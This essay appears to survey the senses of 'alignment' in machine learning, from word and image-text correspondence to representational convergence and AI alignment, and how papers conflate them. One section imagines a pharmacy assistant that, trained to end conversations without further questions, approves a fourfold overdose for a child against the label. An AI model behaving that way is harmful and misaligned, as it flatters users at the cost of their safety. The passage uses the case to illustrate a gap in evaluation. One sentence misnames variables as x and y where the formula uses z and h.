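If all the vectors are identical, uniformity is ln 1 = 0, its worst value. If the vectors of random items are at right angles, the squared distance between them is 2 and uniformity is −4. Wang and Isola showed that the contrastive loss favours both alignment and uniformity when there are very many mismatched examples. Their experiments mostly used two altered copies of one image as the matched pair, but the definitions work equally well for a photograph and its caption.

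Researchers usually score a shared space by retrieval, for example by how often the model ranks the right caption for a photograph first among thousands. A caption counts as right only if it was paired with that photograph in the data. If a batch contains two photographs of dogs on beaches, the contrastive loss penalises the model for matching either photograph with the other's caption, even though that caption describes it correctly.

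### Connecting an image network to a language model

A language model receives each token as a vector, so it can also take in a picture if another component turns the picture into vectors that it can use. LLaVA, a system that Haotian Liu and colleagues presented in 2023, connects CLIP's image network to a language model in this way. Its developers call the first stage of training "feature alignment". They freeze both networks and train only the connection, which in the original version is a single matrix W:

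h = W · z

The image network produces a vector z for each patch of the picture, and a matrix W converts each z into a vector h, which the language model receives as if it were a word. The language model then predicts the picture's caption, and the developers adjust W to make the correct caption more probable. If z has 1,024 numbers and h has 4,096, W has about 4.2 million parameters, or 0.06% as many as a language model with 7 billion.

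Here x is the output of the image network and y is input the language model can work with. A vector h doesn't have to match any particular word's vector, as long as the language model produces the right text from it. Developers can score the connection by the probability of the captions, and later by how well the whole system answers questions about pictures. LLaVA's next stage is training on instructions, which Xiao and Zhu call "instruction alignment" in their textbook, so one model can go through two kinds of alignment, one after the other.

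*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) cites a 2022 experiment in which connecting a frozen image network to a frozen language model with one linear projection was enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them. The two networks must have organised information in partly similar ways before they were connected.

### Matching a picture to its prompt

In research on image generators, "text-image alignment" is the fidelity of a picture to its prompt. One way to measure it is to compare the picture and the prompt in CLIP's shared space. Zhiqiu Lin and colleagues objected in 2024 that CLIP's text network can treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words and confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". They proposed VQAScore, which uses a model that answers questions about pictures:

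VQAScore = P("yes" | picture, "Does this figure show [the prompt]?")

A picture of a grazing horse should get a score near 1 for the first sentence and a much lower one for the second. The score is only as reliable as the model that answers the question. If the model can't count, a picture of a cake with five candles may score as high as one with the six the user asked for.

This use of "alignment" is the closest to the conformity sense, because the prompt is a request and a picture that doesn't match it is wrong. In Gabriel's terms, however, the picture is matched to the user's instruction, which may differ from her intention. If she types "six candles" but means sixteen, a picture of a cake with six candles matches the prompt but isn't what she wanted. Other people's wishes don't affect the score either. If a restaurant owner asked for a realistic photograph of rats in a rival's kitchen,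 a more convincing picture would probably score higher.

### Representational alignment

Muttenthaler and colleagues define representational alignment as how much the internal representations of two or more information processing systems agree. The idea has many other names, including "conceptual alignment" and even "model alignment". Researchers may want to measure this agreement, bring two systems' representations into one space, or change a system to increase the agreement. LLaVA's feature alignment has the second aim.

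Researchers can rarely compare the parts of two systems directly. In a 2008 study, Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared how monkeys and people represent objects, using electrode recordings from the monkeys and brain scans from the people. They used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares relations between stimuli instead of the raw signals. For each species, they calculated how different the responses to every pair of pictures were. They then measured whether ranking the pairs by difference gave the same order in both species.

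For pictures of a cat, a dog and a car, one system might have differences of 0.2 between cat and dog, 0.9 between cat and car, and 0.8 between dog and car, while another has 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The order of the pairs from most to least alike is the same in both systems, so the rank correlation is 1 even though the numbers differ. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure for neural networks, also compares patterns of similarity, and its result doesn't change if one system's vectors are rotated or all scaled by the same factor.

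Sucholutsky and Griffiths, in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), call representational alignment "a specific aspect of AI alignment". That classification is doubtful. Two chess players may see the same threats and weaknesses on the board but want opposite results. Conversely, as Muttenthaler and colleagues point out, two sorting programs can produce the same list in completely different ways. They conclude that representational alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for aligned outputs.

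They still think it could help. What a system represents limits what it can easily learn to do, so differences in representation may explain some differences in behaviour. They also mention "representation engineering", in which researchers find an internal dimension related to honesty and adjust it to make a model more honest. The method is promising, but it requires only that the model has such a dimension, not that the dimension resembles anything in a human brain.

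Sucholutsky and Griffiths found a U-shaped relation, in which models whose representations agreed with people's very closely or very little could learn from fewer examples than models in between, so closer agreement does not always improve performance. Agreement may also depend on which people a model is compared with. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite a study of 1,010 meanings in 41 languages, which found close agreement between languages for numbers and kinship but much less for common actions and natural kinds.

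### Do models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different designs, training objectives and data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this comparison, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks trained on either should come to represent the world that produced both.

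Their theoretical argument concerns networks that learn which observations occur together. Under idealised conditions, the similarity between the vectors of two observations a and b becomes

f(a) · f(b) = ln( P(a and b together) / [P(a) · P(b)] ) + constant

If dogs and leads each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 5%, the logarithm is ln(0.05 / 0.01) = ln 5, or about 1.6. If photographs and texts both record every event exactly, the frequencies are the same in both, so the similarities must also be the same.

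Real photographs and texts do not meet this condition. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture a total solar eclipse. Writers also leave out what everyone knows, such as the colour of bananas. Still, Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on text arranged colours roughly as people perceive them, and so did a representation based on which colours occur together in images.

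Huh and colleagues tested for convergence between vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image-caption pair, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then calculated the share of neighbours the two lists had in common. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Random lists would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

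Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with far more data. With 1,024 pairs, a vision model and a language model scored 0.135. Searching for neighbours among 15 million pairs lowered the score to 0.008, about one shared neighbour for every twelve images. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models find it. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make.

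More data alone does not explain the fall, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Image-text scores also stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. Vision and language representations therefore seem to match on broad categories but not on fine distinctions within them. Koepke and colleagues argue that a shared representation would have to match on both.

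Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see if stronger ones were still moving closer to vision models. When they measured strength by reasoning and knowledge tests, newer models did not follow the earlier trend, and alignment levelled off. The trend partly continued when they measured strength by next-word prediction or everyday common sense. These results count against steady convergence more directly than the low score does, because Huh and colleagues predicted that models would converge and did not claim that they already had. However, Koepke and colleagues varied the vision models much less than the language models, so they did not test what happens as both improve.

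The result also depends on the measure. On another set of images, agreement between vision and language models was 83–92% as high as agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as high when measured by RSA, which gives more weight to fine distinctions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that CKA is sensitive to network size. According to Koepke and colleagues, correcting for this largely removed the evidence for global convergence, but the agreement between nearest neighbours remained.

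Models can have highly similar representations without having learned anything about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models, which produce gibberish, were more aligned with one another than trained ones were, with an average CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) offers newer evidence for convergence and argues that the training objective matters more than model size. A text model with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images, scored 0.184 for alignment with vision, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion parameters. CLIP's text network scored only 0.124, although OpenAI had trained it to match images. A model can therefore succeed at placing images and texts in a shared space without scoring high on representational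 alignment.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds, for each word, the direction in a model's internal space that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. After a rotation, these directions approximately match between vision and language models, even for words that the researchers did not use to find the rotation. When the researchers rotated a word's direction from a text-only model and added it to a vision-language model's representation of one region of a picture, the model changed its description of that region. This is stronger evidence of alignment than a similarity score, because the added direction had the predicted effect. But a vision-language model has already learned to connect pictures with words, so the experiment is less informative about models trained only on pictures.

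### A well-aligned system that nobody wants

A model could score perfectly on all these measures and still not be aligned in the conformity sense. For example, the developers of a pharmacy's assistant that can read photographs and draw pictures might reward it for conversations that end without further questions, and it might learn to tell parents that whatever dose they suggest is fine. If a father photographed a bottle of medicine and asked if he could give his small daughter four spoonfuls, the assistant would say yes, even though it had correctly read on the label that the dose is one.

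| Use of "alignment" | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linking regions to words | Find "the dosing instructions" on the label | Picks the right part of the photograph |
| Shared space | Retrieve the leaflet for the medicine in the photograph | Ranks the right leaflet first |
| Connection to a language model | Describe the photograph | Reads out the label accurately |
| Fidelity to a prompt | Draw "a father giving a child four spoonfuls of medicine" | Shows exactly that |
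| Representational alignment | Judge which medicines are most alike | Agrees closely with pharmacists |

The answer would horrify the father, the pharmacy and the developers. These tests check what the assistant recognises, represents or draws, all of which it does correctly, so none of them would detect the problem. To find it, a tester would have to suggest doses that the label forbids and see whether the assistant objects.

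## Where the senses are confused

A paper can use "alignment" in several senses without misleading readers. Some authors warn that the word is ambiguous, and others use two senses for different parts of their work. Confusion is more likely when an author classifies research that uses one sense of the word under another, though it can be hard to tell whether this is a mistake.

### Warnings

Tianhao Shen and colleagues think that "alignment" on its own suits discussions among AI alignment researchers but is ambiguous in broader contexts. To avoid confusion with bilingual alignment, they say they will write "AI alignment" and "LLM alignment" throughout their survey (LLM means large language model). However, they use "alignment" alone in the title of their chapter on testing models for truthfulness, ethics, toxicity and bias, "Alignment Evaluation". In *What You See is What You Read?*, Yarom,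 Bitton and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same phrase, "text-image alignment evaluation", for checking whether a picture matches a text.

Adding "LLM" no longer shows which sense of "alignment" is meant either. *When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) compares ways of pairing ancient texts with their English translations, and its subtitle refers to "LLM and Agentic Alignment of Classical Texts". Here LLM alignment means that a language model does the aligning, whereas Tianhao Shen and colleagues use the term for aligning the model itself. English allows both readings, just as "student assessment" can mean assessment by students or of them.

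Xiao and Zhu open their chapter on alignment by saying that the word's meaning "varies across different domains and over time". They illustrate the older sense with the example of linking the words of a Chinese sentence to those of an English one, then write that researchers now use the term "more broadly" for agreement with human expectations. "More broadly" is misleading, because the new sense is a different one that does not include the old. Linking Chinese words to English words is not a way of meeting anyone's expectations of a chat model.

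In the previous chapter, Xiao and Zhu also describe aligning a model's responses "with supervision signals", which means fitting the model to examples of correct answers. One of their examples is a model that learns to translate into Chinese when its only instruction is "Translate!". In this sense, almost any training on examples would count as alignment.

Neither warning gives an example of someone confusing the senses. The warnings show that their authors thought confusion was possible, which is weaker evidence than a paper that confuses the senses.

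### Word alignment as preference data

Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024) deliberately combine two senses of "alignment" in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*. When translating, a language model sometimes adds information that isn't in the source (hallucination) or leaves out information that is (omission). They tried to reduce both errors by using an automatic word aligner to compare translations and training a model on those comparisons.

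They started with sentences that people had already translated between English and five other languages: Czech, German, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. For each source sentence, they added translations by ChatGPT and DeepL, or Google Translate in the case of Icelandic. The aligner then linked the source words to words in each translation, and they calculated

coverage = 100 × (source words with at least one link) / (all source words)

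The translation with the highest coverage became "chosen", and the one with the lowest became "rejected". Suppose a German sentence has ten words, and the aligner links nine of them to ChatGPT's translation, eight to DeepL's and seven to the human translator's. The scores are 90, 80 and 70, so ChatGPT's version will be ranked above the human one in the training data.

Wu and colleagues then removed unreliable pairs, those whose two scores differed by less than 5 points or whose translations were too similar in meaning. They also removed pairs where the chosen "translation" seemed to copy the source text, because an aligner readily links a word to a copy of itself. They used the remaining 20,074 pairs to train ALMA-13B, an existing translation model, by DPO, which trains a model directly on comparisons.

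The table sorts the paper's wording by sense.

| Wording | What it refers to | Sense |
|---|---|---|
| "Word alignment" | Links between source words and translated words | Correspondence |
| "Word alignment as preference" | Choosing between translations by the share of source words with links | Preference fitting, with a correspondence score in place of a judge |
| "Better word alignment", as a goal for the model | Translations that leave fewer source words unlinked | Conformity to the source text, measured by correspondence |
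| "LM alignment", in the title of a paper they cite | Training a language model on preferences | Conformity |

Wu and colleagues distinguish the senses by calling their training "preference optimization" and using "alignment" only for words. The less reliable term in their title is "preference", because no person expressed a preference. Most of the chosen translations came from ChatGPT, and the procedure rejected many human translations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the human translations. But good translators often paraphrase, which can leave source words without an obvious counterpart, so the aligner may also have penalised free translations.

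To test the result, Wu and colleagues took the 100 sentences in each language direction on which the original ALMA-13B had scored worst by COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. They asked GPT-4 to estimate how completely each translation covered its source. The average rose from 88.3 to 93.3 out of 100 after training. On the worst 500 sentences, it rose only from 95.3 to 96.5. (For the worst 200, their text gives a gain of 1.63 points, but the averages in their table differ by 2.63.)

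Three volunteers also compared Chinese-to-English translations of the 100 hardest sentences, without knowing which model had produced which. They preferred the new model's translation in about 40% of cases and the old model's in 11%. The share of translations with no omissions rose from 56% to 80%, and the share with no hallucinations from 64% to 76%. The larger gain on omissions makes sense because the coverage score counts only source words, so a translation that covers every source word but adds an invented clause would still score 100.

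These tests probably overstate the new model's improvement. Wu and colleagues picked the sentences on which the old model had scored worst, and some of those low scores must have been bad luck that another model of equal quality would not have repeated. Over the whole test set, BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose slightly, but COMET fell. When they trained the model to imitate the chosen translations without showing it the rejected ones, it did well on the hard sentences but clearly worse than the original on the easy ones. They suspect that it had learned to favour word alignment at the expense of overall quality. The correspondence score was therefore useful for detecting one kind of error but did not adequately define a good translation.

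### Both senses in multimodal surveys

Researchers who work on models that take in images deal with cross-modal alignment and preference training in the same system. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Text-rich Image Understanding*, a 2025 review of models that read documents and other images containing text, handles this by naming the training stages "modality alignment", "instruction alignment" and "preference alignment". In the first two stages, a model learns to predict the next token from correct preceding text. But when people use it, the model has to continue from its own output, so an early mistake can lead to others. The review presents preference alignment as a remedy that also makes the output more consistent with "human values and expectations".

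These names identify the stage under discussion, but "preference" still covers more than people's preferences. The review's main example is Mixed Preference Optimization. When a question has a clear answer, this method sorts responses by whether they are correct, so the model learns to answer correctly. The benefit the review reports is a better score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, which has little to do with human values.

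*Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a roadmap for models that handle several kinds of data, treats one sense of "alignment" as a criterion for judging the other. It has a section on "preference and alignment data", such as rankings or critiques of a model's outputs, which developers use to align what a model generates with human judgements. For generated speech and music, judges assess qualities including naturalness, intelligibility and "text-audio alignment", or how well the audio matches the text. Suppose someone asks for the sound of rain on a tin roof and gets a crackly recording of exactly that and a beautiful recording of rain on leaves. The first has better text-audio alignment, but judges may prefer the second. Training a model on their choices would then align it more closely with preferences but less closely with its prompts.

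Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) are less careful in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. They define hallucination as "misalignment" between the facts in a picture and the text that a model writes about it. They also use "misalignment" for a poor fit between the model's image vectors and text vectors, which they name as a possible cause of hallucination. Their claim that one misalignment may cause the other makes sense only because the word stands for two different relations. The first kind can occur without the second. For example, a model might receive usable image vectors and still report a laptop on an empty desk, because desks in its training data usually had laptops on them.

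The same survey mentions "capability misalignment", where instruction training requires answers beyond what a model knows, and then discusses aligning models with human preferences. A reader can usually tell which sense applies from the surrounding sentence, but searching the document for "misalignment" would turn up three different problems.

Liu and colleagues also list one method in two places. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023), Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on human preferences and used it to discourage hallucination. Liu and colleagues first list it among ways to improve the connection between the image network and the language model, and describe it as using RLHF "to align different modalities". In the next section, they list it among ways to improve the language model, and describe it as training to "align with human preferences".

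This is defensible, because the paper is relevant to both topics. Sun and colleagues used preference training and hoped it would make the text agree with the picture. But the first description suggests that the method brings image vectors and text vectors closer together, whereas the reward depends on which answers people prefer. Liu and colleagues mention the paper alongside one by Jiang and colleagues that does add a training objective for bringing the two kinds of vectors together, and only that second paper is about modality alignment in the usual sense.

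### Is accurate image description AI alignment?

Jha and colleagues illustrate Task Reliability, the ideal that an aligned system does what people want it to do, with the example of aligning "a vision model to produce accurate textual descriptions of images". They cite the hallucination survey by Liu and colleagues and the paper by Yarom and colleagues.

The case for calling this a mistake is strongest for the second citation. Yarom and colleagues call a text and an image aligned if the image accurately shows all the details in the text. The image may show more than the text mentions, so a photograph of a dog and a cat is aligned with "a dog", but a photograph of only a dog is not aligned with "a dog and a cat". This definition does not mention anyone's wishes. They assembled 31,855 text-image pairs to test automatic checks for alignment. In 19,501 of these pairs, or 61%, a person wrote the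 text and no AI system generated the image, so the pair contains no system's behaviour that could be aligned with anything.

Yarom and colleagues needed captions that contradicted their pictures, so they instructed a language model, PaLM, to write some. For a picture of a knife next to some carrots, it replaced "knife" with "spoon". When people checked the captions for one set of photographs, their verdicts agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. PaLM was aligned under Task Reliability because it did what the researchers wanted, which was to write text that was misaligned with the image.

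However, a person who asks a model to describe a photograph nearly always wants an accurate description, so each invented detail is a failure to do what she wants. Jha and colleagues define Task Reliability broadly enough to cover any task, and Varshney and colleagues count competence as part of alignment. Yarom and colleagues show that a system can use their scores to choose, from several generated pictures, the one that best fits the user's prompt, in which case better agreement between text and image also serves the user better.

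The overlap exists because Task Reliability is broad, not because the word is shared. Developers want correct links from a word aligner just as they want good moves from a chess program, so word alignment and chess would be equally good examples. Jha and colleagues were distinguishing uses of the term "AI alignment", and the work of Yarom and colleagues is not evidence about that term. The survey by Liu and colleagues is better evidence because part of it concerns human preferences. The paper by Sun and colleagues would have been a clearer choice, since they trained a model on people's judgements to make it describe pictures accurately.

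One doubtful citation doesn't show how often authors class papers under the wrong sense, and Jha and colleagues give no count that would.

### The effect on literature searches

Searching titles for "alignment" returns papers about translations, pictures and DNA as well as papers on human values. Extra search terms only partly solve this problem. Adding "LLM" finds *DAMA* (2025), a paper on preference training with the subtitle "Data- and Model-aware Alignment of Multi-modal LLMs". But it also finds Metzger's paper on classical texts and misses the survey by Tianhao Shen and colleagues, whose title spells out "Large Language Model". Adding "preference" finds the translation study by Wu and colleagues and misses *DAMA*.

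The word "feedback" doesn't reliably indicate a paper on RLHF either. *Mismatch Quest* (2023) is subtitled "Visual and Textual Feedback for Image-Text Misalignment", but its feedback consists of explanations of why a caption doesn't match its picture. Searching titles for the exact word "alignment" also misses *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey whose keywords include "MLLM alignment" (the first M is for "multimodal"). The papers that introduced InstructGPT and DPO have no form of the word in their titles.

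Excluding terms can also remove relevant papers. A researcher who excluded every title containing "translation" to avoid papers on bilingual dictionaries would miss Wu and colleagues' experiment, which is a useful example of what happens when developers replace human judges with an automatic score.

These errors matter most when somebody counts titles without reading the papers. If a third of 1,500 search results concern translation or images, counting them all overstates the research on human values by half. It could also make that research appear to be growing quickly when the growth was in image models. Tianhao Shen and colleagues cite a count by Kirchner and colleagues in which publications on AI alignment rose from fewer than 20 a year to over 400 by 2017. Nobody could have detected that rise by searching for the word "alignment" alone, because other fields were already using it in far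 more papers, as Mark Liberman's counts suggest.

### How to tell which sense a paper uses

A reader can usually tell which sense a paper uses from its abstract or methods section, by checking what it matches with what and then how it scores success. If it matches words, passages, pictures or their vectors, and the score depends on whether they belong together, it uses the correspondence sense. If it compares an AI system's behaviour or goals with what people want, intend or value, it uses the conformity sense. When a paper uses the word in several ways, each use needs its own check.

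The use of human judges doesn't show which sense of "alignment" is meant. Yarom and colleagues asked three crowdworkers whether each image presented "all the details described in the text correctly". All three gave the same answer in 80% of cases, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. Like annotators who mark word links, the crowdworkers were reporting a fact about the pair, in this case an image and its text. If the sense is still unclear, it helps to imagine that people wanted something else. A chat model would need different training if its developers wanted it to be rude, but the link between "Haus" and "house" would stay the same.

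The table applies this procedure to five titles.

| Title | What the paper matches | Standard of success | Sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, "Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning" | Words in a sentence and in its translation | Hand-marked links | Correspondence |
| *Mismatch Quest*, "Visual and Textual Feedback for Image-Text Misalignment" | Captions and pictures | People's own explanations of the mismatch | Correspondence |
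| *DAMA*, "Data- and Model-aware Alignment of Multi-modal LLMs" | A model's answers and human preferences | Recorded preferences between answers | Conformity |
| Metzger, "Embedding, LLM and Agentic Alignment of Classical Texts and Their Translations" | Segments of a source text and passages of English | Pairings that human editors made or checked | Correspondence |
| Sun and colleagues, "Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF" | A model's answers about pictures and human preferences | A reward model trained on preferences | Conformity |

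Metzger's paper is hard to classify because its scoring also resembles preference training. Metzger took 452 texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan, joined the English passages of each into one continuous text, and had seven systems match the English to the source segments. The systems built on a language model recovered 93–94% of the editors' pairings, and the best of the others recovered 77%. Three language models then judged the pairings that differed from the editors'. They rated most of them defensible and agreed on a serious error in at most 0.14% of all segments. So there wasn't always one right answer, and AI judges gave the final verdict, as they often do in preference data. But the judges were deciding whether an English passage translates a given segment, so the paper still uses "alignment" in the correspondence sense.

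The paper by Sun and colleagues is difficult for the opposite reason, since its subject is whether text agrees with pictures, but its standard comes from people's choices between answers. If those people had preferred flattering descriptions, training could have made the model's descriptions less faithful to the pictures.
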